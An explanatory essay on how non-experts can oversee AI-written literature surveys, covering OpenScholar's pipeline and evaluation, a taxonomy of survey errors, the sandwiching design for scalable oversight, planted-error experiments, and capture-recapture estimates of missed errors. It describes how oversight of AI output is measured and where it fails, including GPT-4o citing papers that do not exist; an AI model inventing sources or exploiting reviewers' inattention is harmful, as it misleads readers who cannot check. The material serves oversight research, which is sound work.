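# Machine-written technical surveys as a test of non-expert oversight

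## What machine-written surveys are and how they go wrong

A technical survey, or literature review, summarises and compares the published research on a technical question. AI systems now write such surveys in minutes, in fluent prose and with long lists of references, but the people who ask for them often lack the knowledge to judge the result. Machine-written surveys are therefore an example of scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot reliably judge unaided.

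The problem grows with the volume of output. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research tools up to June 2026 and found that AI systems produce plausible research texts faster than they can verify them. One system it describes produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

### Why readers rely on surveys

People read surveys largely to avoid reading the papers themselves. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (Smyth and Cunningham, 2025) describes surveys as overviews that help researchers who are new to an area and point to gaps in it. A systematic review follows a protocol, with a fixed question and explicit rules about which studies to include, so that a second team should reach roughly the same findings. A meta-analysis also pools the studies' numbers. A narrative review has no protocol and relies on its author's judgement. Among almost 17 million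 papers from 2000 to 2024, Smyth and Cunningham identified 642,689 reviews, 61 per cent of them narrative. A survey that an AI system writes on request is usually closest to a narrative review, but it lacks the expert author whose judgement is the reason to trust one.

Citation records suggest how much surveys displace the work they cover. In *Creative destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied millions of journal articles and found that papers generally lose a large share of their future citations once a review has cited them, because later authors typically cite the review instead. Citations don't show what researchers read, but an error in a widely used survey can still spread widely before anyone checks it against the original.

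For *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) collected 10,063 computer-science papers with survey-like titles, posted between 2020 and 2024 on the preprint server arXiv, which has since tightened its rule on surveys. The number of surveys was already rising before language models became common, and it grew faster around 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals appeared. Smyth and Cunningham found that reviews from 2024 contain more of the vocabulary that language models overuse ("delve", "intricacies") than ordinary papers do. This is evidence that language models helped to write the reviews, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviews contain.

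### How an AI system writes one

OpenScholar answers research questions with short, cited surveys. A team led by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it and released the code and data. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *OpenScholar*, the preprint of a paper that later appeared in Nature.

When a user types a question, the system searches 45 million open-access papers for relevant passages. The team split these papers into about 234 million blocks of 250 words. A small neural network turns the question and each block into a list of numbers, and the system takes the 100 blocks whose numbers are closest to the question's. It adds material from a keyword search of the Semantic Scholar database, which favours highly cited papers, and from a web search of academic sites.

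Another network then takes the question together with each candidate block and scores the block's relevance. The system gives extra weight to much-cited papers and keeps at most three blocks from any one paper. In the team's tests on questions that span several papers, the language model that does the writing received the ten best blocks, about 2,500 words in total. It therefore writes the first draft from extracts, which may omit a condition the author stated a page earlier.

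Many survey-writing systems draw up an outline at this point, and Lin and colleagues list disordered outlines among the typical faults of machine-written surveys. OpenScholar skips the outline, and its language model writes a draft in which each citation marker points to one of the blocks. The same model then writes up to three comments on the draft, for instance that it covers results from only one type of task. If a comment calls for new material, the system searches again. The model revises the text one comment at a time.

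Finally, the model looks through the answer for statements that need support and adds citations where they are missing. This means it can write a sentence first and look for a supporting passage afterwards, whereas a careful author starts from the source. Because the same model drafts, criticizes and checks the answer, a misreading in the draft can go uncorrected.

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) names several successors to OpenScholar, including DR Tulu, which searches in multiple steps and writes longer texts. Long, cited surveys like these, written by an AI agent that finds and reads the sources itself, are usually called deep research reports.

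### What the Nature evaluation measured

In February 2026 Nature published the team's evaluation, in which 16 scientists compared AI answers with answers that experts had written. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), the scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51 per cent of the time when it ran on the team's own small model, and 70 per cent when it ran on GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. They preferred GPT-4o's answer 32 per cent of the time when it ran without OpenScholar's search.

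According to the preprint, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote and answered 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. The judges had similar qualifications, and most had also written answers, though nobody judged answers to their own questions. For each question, they saw a model's answer and an expert's answer, scored both for organisation, coverage and relevance, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took about five minutes.

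In five minutes, a judge can see which answer covers more ground but doesn't have time to open the cited papers. Asai and colleagues reviewed 59 of the judges' written explanations and found that 29 per cent mentioned coverage and 9 per cent mentioned citations. They warn that the judges may have paid more attention to the quality of the writing than to whether the facts and citations were right.

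The team's own figures support this warning. They separately computed an automatic citation score from 0 to 100, based on whether statements have citations and whether those citations support them. On the questions the judges saw, OpenScholar scored 42.8 with the small model and 37.5 with GPT-4o, so the version the judges preferred had worse citations. GPT-4o alone scored 0.7, mainly because most of the papers it cited did not exist. The score is rough, since it can penalise a sentence whose support is in the next one, but that does not explain a result this low. Scientists still preferred GPT-4o's answer to the expert's in about a third of comparisons, called a tie in another 14 per cent, and gave it the highest marks of the three systems for organisation.

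Length is another possible confounder. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) gives average lengths of 1,447 and 706 words for answers from the two OpenScholar versions, against 424 for the experts. To test this, the team had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the answers to around 333 words. Judges still preferred the short version or called a tie in 75 per cent of cases, so length alone does not account for the result. The evaluation is good evidence that scientists find such answers useful, but a false sentence would have made an answer lose the comparison only if a judge noticed it.

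### Three kinds of error

Some errors in a survey are internal, meaning that a reader can catch them from the text alone because it contradicts itself or its reasoning fails. For example, a patient reader with no training can notice that a survey reports a method's accuracy on the same test as 84 per cent on one page and 48 per cent on another.

A reader can find a source error by comparing a claim with the work it cites. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which also tested how well specialists catch such mistakes, gives an example from a deep research report on HIV prevention. According to the report, 75 per cent of American participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injectable drug to a daily pill. The press release cited for this claim mentions neither the trial nor the figure.

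A field error is a claim that matches its cited source but is wrong or misleading given the wider literature. Another report in the same collection stated that some researchers had proposed training dedicated models to score long texts, and cited a 2025 paper. The paper does contain that statement, but the work it refers to used existing language models as judges and trained no such model. A reader who checked the citation would therefore have found support for the false claim. Huang and colleagues distinguish between support by a text and support by scientific consensus, because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

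Omissions are even harder to spot, because there is no sentence to check. Lin and colleagues write that machine-written surveys often miss influential papers and cite obscure ones. They also found that any two of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic shared 60 to 70 per cent of their references, which they consider a possible sign of a common AI origin. They give no comparable figure for surveys written by people, so the overlap is weak evidence at most.

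Huang and colleagues, writing in March 2026, instead group 22 types of error by the stage of work at which they arise. Collection errors happen while a system gathers evidence, for example when it invents a source, credits a finding to the wrong authors, relies on a retracted paper or leaves out a larger study with contrary results. Analysis errors happen while it interprets that evidence, as when it garbles a number, treats a correlation as a cause or blends two studies into one. Generalisation errors happen when it states the conclusion, for example by stretching a result to a new population or presenting one small study as settled fact.

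Knowing the stage at which an error occurred helps a developer find the faulty part of a system, but does not show who could catch the error. An invented reference and an omitted counter-study are both collection errors, but anyone with a search engine can find out that a reference is invented, while only someone who knows that the counter-study exists can notice that it is missing.

Such errors are common in important claims. Huang and colleagues built a test set from 15 reports, and 27 per cent of the claims they had not tampered with lacked adequate support. The rate across whole reports is probably lower, because they chose important and suspicious-looking claims.

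### One missing word

Gradient descent is a standard method for finding where a function is smallest, and variants of it train neural networks. It takes a step downhill from the current point, with a length proportional to the slope, and repeats. A function is smooth if its slope cannot change faster than a fixed rate L. It is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) gives the standard result that, on a smooth convex function, if each step is 1/L times the slope, the gap between the function's value and its minimum after k steps is of order 1/k.

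Suppose a survey cites this result but drops the word "convex": "On smooth functions, gradient descent closes the gap to the minimum at a rate of order 1/k." The sentence is now false, though it reads as well as before.

The proof depends on the missing word, "convex". Let Δₖ be the gap after k steps, gₖ the steepness at that point and R the distance from the starting point to the minimum. Smoothness alone guarantees that each step lowers the function by at least gₖ²/(2L). Convexity adds that Δₖ ≤ R·gₖ, so a large gap means a steep slope and therefore a large improvement. Together they give Δₖ₊₁ ≤ Δₖ − Δₖ²/(2LR²), which implies Δₖ ≤ 2LR²/k. Without convexity, a flat spot can lie far above the minimum. For example, the function f(x) = x²/20 − cos x is smooth, with L = 1.1, and has its minimum of −1 at x = 0. Starting from x = 6, gradient descent moves into a side valley near x = 5.7 and stays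 there, about 1.8 above the minimum.

A lay reader sees a precise statement with a citation and has no reason to doubt it. The reader could catch the error only if the survey mentions elsewhere that gradient descent can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one, and the reader notices that the two passages conflict.

A reader who opens the source has a better chance of catching the error, even without following the proof. The theorem in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) assumes that the function is convex and smooth, while the survey's sentence mentions only smoothness. The reader must still recognize that the omission matters. A hasty check can also miss the error. In *Convex Optimization* (2014), the relevant section is headed "Gradient descent for smooth functions", which seems to confirm the survey's sentence, and the assumption of convexity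 appears only in the text below.

A specialist can spot the error without checking a source. According to the sentence, gradient descent will find the minimum of any smooth function that has one, but anyone who has worked with non-convex functions knows that it can fail. A tired specialist may still miss the error, because a similar statement is true: on smooth non-convex functions with a minimum, the smallest squared steepness reached in k steps shrinks at order 1/k.

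Dropping the word is thus a source error. Huang and colleagues would class it as "conditional collapse", a generalisation error in which a necessary qualifier is lost. The example would instead be a field error if the survey kept "convex" and accurately cited an old textbook for the claim that no known gradient method beats 1/k on such functions. The source would support the claim, and only a reader who knows the later literature would object that Yurii Nesterov published a method of order 1/k² in 1983.

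### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert is a judge who lacks the specialist knowledge to assess a claim unaided. This includes both the lay reader in the example and a scientist from a nearby field, since expertise is a matter of degree and is narrower than job titles suggest.

Huang and colleagues noticed this when they tried to check deep research reports themselves. An annotator with doctoral-level training in reinforcement learning for language models often worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval-augmented generation, the search-then-write technique behind OpenScholar. Specialists in retrieval-augmented generation had the same trouble with reinforcement learning reports, although both topics belong to research on language models. Annotators who had moved on to a new topic were also less familiar with recent work on their old one. These are informal observations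 from a pilot, without error rates, but they fit a caution from Asai and colleagues that their judges may have missed finer differences on questions outside their immediate areas. Adding a second annotator did not reliably help. Second annotators whose specialty was slightly off the topic frequently deferred to the first, which can raise the measured agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

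## How a survey becomes a measured test of oversight

To measure how well non-experts oversee a machine-written survey, researchers have to know which of its claims are false. The non-experts cannot tell them, and the pilot by Huang and colleagues suggests that a scientist from a neighbouring topic may not be able to either. Researchers can ask better-qualified people to judge the outcome, or they can insert errors themselves and keep a list of them.

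### The sandwiching design

Sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, relies on better-qualified judges. It is called sandwiching because the AI model's ability at the chosen task lies between those of two groups of people. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a working experiment at the AI company Anthropic.

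The design has three parties. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some of the knowledge it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it when someone simply asks. The experts could supervise the model properly, but stay out of the experiment until the end.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any clinician, along with a great deal of outdated and false material. A group without medical training tries to get only sound advice from it. They may question the model however they like, but they may not consult clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians then assess the result.

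The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust or question the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then compare the result with what the model achieves under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use that comparison to improve the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. The goal is a technique that lets non-experts get the inner loop right on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to make this comparison once a model surpasses every expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a 2026 paper on non-experts who guide a model as it plans software, also measures the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

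Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it. They also used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so an answer key replaced the experts. A list of planted errors can serve as the answer key for a survey.

### Where surveys fit the design and where they strain it

A sandwiching project needs a trusted measure of success, a model that is better at the task than the non-experts, and a way for the non-experts to steer it. Unaided non-experts must also fall well short of the experts, or a new technique has nothing to improve.

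A long survey contains hundreds of claims, most of which can be checked against an existing source, so a single document supplies hundreds of small tests. The survey as a whole, however, has no single right answer, since two competent authors can choose different papers and emphasise different findings. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, separates whether claims are supported from whether relevant information is missing. Both matter because a survey of ten safe sentences could pass a test of support and still be useless. To score coverage, benchmark developers need a list of what a good report should contain, which they take from expert reports, Wikipedia, machine-generated criteria or maps of the research. Every such list reflects someone's view of what matters. A count of false claims is a firmer measure, but it doesn't capture omissions.

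Experts can also be wrong about individual claims. In the study by Huang and colleagues, specialists working alone made so many mistakes that the team keeps its answer key open to revision. A checker that disagrees with the key must submit evidence, and an auditor settles the dispute. Fixed keys cause problems even with simpler material. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found that the standard scoring rule for AI answers to database questions rejected "0.83" where the key had "83%", and that some answers in the key were wrong.

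A system that searches millions of papers will turn up more relevant work than a lay reader could, so readers who know less than the model are easy to find. Experts who know more are harder to find. A model may know the literature on a narrow question better than any one specialist, who could then mark a true claim as false because it is unfamiliar. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) suggests a partial remedy. A specialist who cannot pick the right answer can often rule out a wrong one, as when a cardiologist is sure that a patient's problem is not the heart. With enough of these partial verdicts, researchers can estimate a system's accuracy without a full answer key. However, the method works on questions with a fixed set of options, which a survey does not have.

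Readers can steer a survey-writing system by asking for the passage behind a claim or telling it to search for contrary results. If they only mark errors, the experiment measures how well unaided supervision works, which is the baseline that any oversight technique has to beat. Readers cannot get the system to find a decisive paper that is missing from its database, so researchers should separate the errors the model could have corrected from those it could not.

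The original design bars non-experts from using anything experts have written. This rule fits surveys badly because experts wrote the sources that a survey cites. Without those sources, readers have no fair chance of catching a source error. An experiment that allows the sources departs from strict sandwiching but is closer to a real reader's situation.

### Planted and natural errors

When researchers plant an error, they know where it is and what the sentence said before, so they can count how many planted errors a reader missed, even if no expert could have found them all. They can also choose the type of error. In the gradient descent example, deleting the word "convex" from an accurate sentence is enough to plant a source error.

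*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists typical alterations to research papers. A speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 times in the introduction, while the results section keeps the original figure. A claim that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" becomes a claim that it "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Training and test data originally described as non-overlapping are now described as the same data.

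Some alterations matter far more than others. When Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model contradict randomly chosen sentences, some were claims in the abstract and others were trivial details. They then had a model map the links between each paper's claims, evidence and methods, and measured severity by the number of links between an altered statement and the nearest main claim, with fewer links meaning a more severe error. This gave them 1,164 altered versions of 257 papers. The AI review systems they tested found fewer of the errors further from the main claims, which suggests that the measure is meaningful.

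Most planted-error tests cover fewer kinds of error than they appear to. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to plant more than 13,000 errors in 623 papers, but its instructions required every error to be detectable from the text alone, which restricts the test to internal errors. To plant a source error, an experimenter has to change every mention of the fact in the survey, because a leftover correct figure would reveal the error to a reader who never opens the source. Field errors take the most work, because someone who knows the literature must find a published claim that later research has overturned and have the survey cite it accurately. An omission is easy to plant by deleting the paragraph on a contrary study, but the experimenter must then decide what a reader has to write to get credit for noticing it.

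Natural errors are the ones people face, but nobody has a full list of them. Researchers usually collect errors that someone has already noticed, which skews the sample. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared natural and planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The natural bugs came from answers in which a human rater had already pointed out a problem, so they were bugs a person could catch. Contractors planted subtle bugs and were asked to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average.

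Teo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their review system found more than 70 per cent of the contradictions planted in main claims. On papers withdrawn from arXiv because of real errors, it identified the error 16 per cent of the time under a strict matching rule and 26 per cent under a looser one. The wording of the planted errors may explain part of the gap. Human raters who audited 50 of them judged that 34 per cent did not follow smoothly from the neighbouring sentences and that 8 per cent sounded obviously AI-generated. But the rates are hard to compare, because the 70 per cent covers only the most serious contradictions. The withdrawn papers also came mainly from mathematics and physics, whereas the system was built for machine-learning papers.

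Planted errors can thus be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on who plants them and how. A high score on planted errors does not show that a reader would catch the mistakes an AI system makes on its own. Planted errors are better suited to comparisons, such as between lay readers and specialists who read the same altered text, though clumsy wording may help one group more than the other.

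Planted and natural errors also test different things, and Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used both to evaluate an automated checker in *To Err Is Human*. To measure how much the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written, and it found 60 per cent of them. They also examined 316 objections it had raised to 60 published papers, to see how far its objections could be trusted, and confirmed 83 per cent.

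### Recall, precision and false alarms

A reader who goes through a survey claim by claim can be right or wrong in two ways. Call a false claim that the reader marks as wrong a hit, and one that the reader accepts a miss. A true claim that the reader marks as wrong is a false alarm, and one that the reader accepts is a correct acceptance. Then:

- recall = hits / (hits + misses)
- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
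- false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct acceptances)

Suppose a survey has 400 claims, 20 of them false, and a reader flags 30 per cent of the false claims and 5 per cent of the true ones.

| | Marked as wrong | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| True claims | 19 | 361 | 380 |
| Total | 25 | 375 | 400 |

The reader finds 6 errors, misses 14 and raises 19 false alarms. Precision is 6/25, or 24 per cent, so about three out of four objections are mistaken, although the reader wrongly doubts only one true claim in twenty. True claims far outnumber errors in this survey, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits.

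The overall share of correct verdicts would be a poor measure. This reader judges 367 of the 400 claims correctly, or 92 per cent, while someone who accepts every claim unread gets 95 per cent right. Recall alone is also a poor measure, since a reader who marks every claim as wrong has a recall of 100 per cent. An experiment therefore has to report both recall and the false-alarm rate.

Precision also depends on how many errors the text contains. If 100 of the 400 claims were false, the same reader would find 30 errors and raise 15 false alarms, so precision would rise to 67 per cent with no change in skill. Planting many errors in a text therefore makes readers' objections look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better from one text to another, provided readers don't become more suspicious as they find more errors.

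All these figures depend on what counts as a hit. In one of Teo and colleagues' cases, an author had withdrawn a paper because of a flaw in a lemma, and the AI review complained that the lemma's proof was not convincing. This was a miss under the strict rule, and the researchers introduced the looser rule because of cases like it. A survey experiment needs a similar rule for readers who underline the right sentence for the wrong reason. McAleese and colleagues gave their raters the original description of each bug, which made the raters agree more often, and did not tell them who had written the critique. They also found that contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, so whoever plants an error should not score the readers' answers.

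### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Recall on natural errors is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many there are. Software engineers have the same problem with bugs. The article *Software Quality* describes a solution that Harlan Mills of IBM set out in 1972. One member of a team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others search for faults of any kind. If they find 70 of 100 inserted faults, they have probably found about 70 per cent of the original ones too.

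Let S be the number of planted errors, s the number of those that the reader finds, and n the number of natural errors that the reader finds. If the reader finds the same share of both kinds, then n/N = s/S, and the total number of natural errors is

N = nS/s

Suppose researchers add 10 false claims to the survey above. The reader finds 3 of them, along with 6 natural errors. The estimated total is 6 × 10/3 = 20 natural errors, which leaves 14 undetected.

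The result depends on planted and natural errors being equally easy to find. If the planted errors are twice as easy to find, a recall of 30 per cent on them corresponds to 15 per cent on natural errors. The 6 natural errors found then come from a total of 40, so 34 remain instead of 14. For field errors the gap could be much wider, because a non-expert may have almost no chance of finding them.

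Only confirmed errors should go into the formula. If the researchers counted all 25 of the reader's objections to the original claims as natural errors, they would get 25 × 10/3, or about 83, which is too high by a factor of 4.2 (1 divided by the precision of 24 per cent). A November 2026 paper on computer-checked mathematics, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, derives the same factor for estimates that compare a complete list with one containing false entries. Ecologists have had the same problem when counting wild animals, because a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

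The small number of planted errors also makes the estimate uncertain. A reader with a true recall of 30 per cent will find exactly 3 of 10 planted errors only about a quarter of the time. The estimate would be 30 if the reader found 2 of them, and 15 if the reader found 4.

Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 263 confirmed errors in the 60 papers. By the same reasoning, if its recall there was also 60 per cent, the papers contained about 438 errors and it missed about 175. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the recall figure comes from errors planted in other papers.

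Two independent readers can produce an estimate without any planted errors. The mathematician George Pólya published the argument for proofreaders in 1976. Say that one reader finds a share p of the N errors and the other a share q, so that their finds are a = pN and b = qN. If the two are independent, they have about m = pqN finds in common. Multiplying a by b and dividing by m leaves

N = ab/m

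*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) points out that no rigorous theorem supported Pólya's argument, and proves one. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method back to counts of fish in 1896 and waterfowl in 1930.

If one reader finds 6 errors, the other finds 10, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 10/3 = 20. Together they have found 13, so about 7 remain. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives a direct formula for the errors both missed, (a − m)(b − m)/m, where a and b are the numbers each reader found and m is the number both found. It also gives 7.

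Now suppose the two readers have similar training and notice and miss the same kinds of error, so that both find 5 of the same errors. The formula then gives a total of only 12. Together they have found 11 different errors, so the estimate implies that 1 is left, when 9 are left if the true total is still 20.

A report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), explains why the estimate can be too high or too low. Two people who search in different ways will find few of the same errors, which makes the estimate too high. If some errors are harder for everyone to find, both people find mostly the easy ones, and the formula in effect estimates only the number of easy errors. The second bias is more worrying for surveys, because two lay readers may both notice a contradiction between two pages while neither has any chance of spotting an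 outdated claim with an accurate citation. A low estimate from such readers is therefore weak evidence that the survey is sound.

The formula also divides by zero when the readers have no finds in common, as Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes. A standard correction, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives about 18 in the example with 3 shared finds. It does not correct for errors that both readers tend to miss.

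The method can also estimate omissions, which are otherwise hard to count. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* applies it to literature searches. Two people look for relevant papers separately, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many papers both have missed. Here too, the simple formula assumes that every paper is equally easy to find. If both searches favour highly cited work, as OpenScholar's does, they will miss the same obscure papers and the estimate will be too low.

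### What a good experiment needs

Because expertise is a matter of degree, an experiment should include several levels of it, for example lay readers, scientists from a nearby field and specialists in the survey's topic. The specialists' results show how many of the errors a well-informed person can find. Researchers should test participants' knowledge beforehand. Bowman and colleagues recruited ten non-experts and left two out of the results because they were too good. One answered 84 per cent of the exam questions correctly without help, while the others averaged 57 per cent. Keeping these two would have undermined the design, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping them made it harder to observe cases in which the model was no help.

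All groups need the same amount of time, or differences in patience will look like differences in knowledge. The time limit also affects what the experiment measures. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, which forced them to rely on the model. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues typically took about 50 minutes per answer. A test of how people use surveys in practice should allow roughly the time they would normally spend. Repeating the test with a longer limit would show whether more time helps.

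The test should vary access to sources, for example by giving some readers only the survey and others the cited papers as well. Access should raise recall on source errors much more than on internal ones. If it doesn't, the readers probably aren't opening the papers. If the survey is already online, readers with open web search could find the original and compare the two versions, a risk Teo and colleagues warn about in their own benchmark. Using an unpublished survey avoids this.

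To find out whether an AI assistant or a checklist helps, researchers need to randomly assign some people to a control group that works without it. If the same people work both with and without it, the order matters. Bowman and colleagues' participants answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, so any practice effect would have made the model look less useful. But they also saw the correct answer after every question, which Bowman and colleagues list as a limitation because real overseers must decide for themselves when a method has become reliable. Readers of a survey should therefore get no feedback until the experiment is over.

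The number of planted errors has to be large. If finding one error doesn't change the chance of finding another, a measured recall of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points with 10 errors and 9 points with 100. The errors should be spread over many surveys, because a reader who has found five mistakes on a page will start to distrust the rest.

Some of the surveys should contain no errors, because a reader who knows that every survey has them will search harder than readers normally do. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a similar mix, in which 36 people worked with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect, and sometimes visibly failed. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident, which is a good reason to record how sure readers are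 of each verdict.

Clean surveys are hard to find. Huang and colleagues found many unsupported claims in reports they had not altered. Specialists can vet a survey in advance, but they will miss some of the errors that were already there. When a reader objects to a supposedly clean passage, someone has to check the objection before counting it as a false alarm, because the reader may be right.

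## Journal reviewers tested with planted errors

Medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test their reviewers long before language models existed. Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks a few researchers to read it, list its faults and recommend whether to accept it. This process, peer review, is the main routine check that experts make on scientific texts.

### The BMJ trial

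One of the most thorough planted-error experiments took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested how many errors the journal's reviewers find and whether training helps them find more. A second paper on the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), looked at which errors the reviewers caught.

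The team took three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and disguised the locations. They then added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each report. The team chose trials that compared ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, because these topics apply to every branch of medicine and reviewers wouldn't need a particular specialty to judge them.

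The 607 reviewers who took part were about half of those the team had considered. The team randomly assigned them to a full-day workshop, a self-study package or no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before training began. The second paper went out two to three months after the training and the third after about six months. Reviewers had three weeks for each paper and received the BMJ's usual guidance but no pay. They knew the papers were part of a study. Two researchers, who did not know which group each reviewer was in, counted the errors each reviewer reported, and their counts agreed closely.

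On average, reviewers found 2.58 (29 per cent) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30 per cent) in the second and 3.0 (33 per cent) in the third. The slight rise is not good evidence that reviewers improve with practice, because two of the three groups had received training by then. Also, the people who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (2.11) than those who stayed (2.67).

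Reviewers also varied widely around these averages. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and the number of errors they found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29 per cent chance of finding each error, independently of the other errors, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore much better at the task than others, or tried much harder.

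An earlier experiment at the same journal gave a similar result. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues reported that they had inserted eight errors into a paper the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two of the errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number of errors found. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey, still puts the share of errors that reviewers catch in controlled trials at between a quarter and a third.

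### Which errors reviewers caught

In all three BMJ papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance influences who gets the treatment. For example, doctors might steer healthier patients towards it, which makes the treatment look better than it is. Anyone trained to read clinical trials learns to check for this. Even so, only a little over 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper pointed it out. Among the other reviewers, the figure was below 40 per cent for each paper.

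In their 2008 analysis, Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss major errors concerning a study's context. Judging context probably takes knowledge that is not in the manuscript, whereas a reviewer can spot a bad randomisation procedure from its description.

Reviewers also miss internal errors, which can be found without outside knowledge. Also in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* (Lippert, Callaham and Lo, 2011), 68 per cent of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

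Reviewers seem to check a paper less closely when it reports a positive result. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical. Readers may be similarly lenient with a survey that reaches the conclusions they hoped for.

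A more recent experiment measured what people notice when they aren't told to look for errors. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, had 687 academics and 113 students rate the quality of a short psychology abstract. The academics answered in early 2020. For 393 participants, the abstract gave a p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance alone could produce a result, as below .001 instead of the correct .01. Readers could have detected the mistake from the test statistic printed beside it.

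After rating the abstract, participants named the three aspects that had mattered most to their judgement. Only three in 393 identified the error, and ratings were practically the same with and without it. Some participants may have noticed the wrong value but thought it too minor to list, so this count may understate how many noticed it. However, a reader who notices an error but gives the text the same rating has not provided much oversight.

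### Do reviewers stop once they can reject?

Journals ask reviewers to recommend whether to publish a paper, and two or three serious faults are enough to justify rejection. A busy reviewer may stop looking after finding that many, so the number of errors listed in a review may understate how many the reviewer could have found.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, was a reviewer in the BMJ's eight-error experiment and did not know it was an experiment. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh recalls listing three fatal flaws, telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering a fuller list, which they never requested. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper.

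Early stopping cannot fully explain the short lists of errors, because many reviewers did not recommend rejection. The editors thought all three papers deserved rejection, but about a quarter of the untrained reviewers recommended something milder for the second and third. If early stopping were the main reason for the short lists, these reviewers should have listed more errors than those who recommended rejection, since they had not yet found grounds to reject. The 2008 analysis found that they listed fewer. Early stopping may still have shortened the lists of those who did recommend rejection.

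A cleaner test is to ask people only to find errors. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 people a published paper on stem-cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to examine its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not all be true. The errors were already in the paper rather than planted. For example, it reported that 18.1 per cent of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient is half a per cent of the group. It also gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7.

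The team knew of 37 discrepancies beforehand, and the readers found two more. On average, a reader missed 95.3 per cent of the 39, and 62 per cent of readers found none. Even the most frequently noticed discrepancy was missed by 82 per cent of readers.

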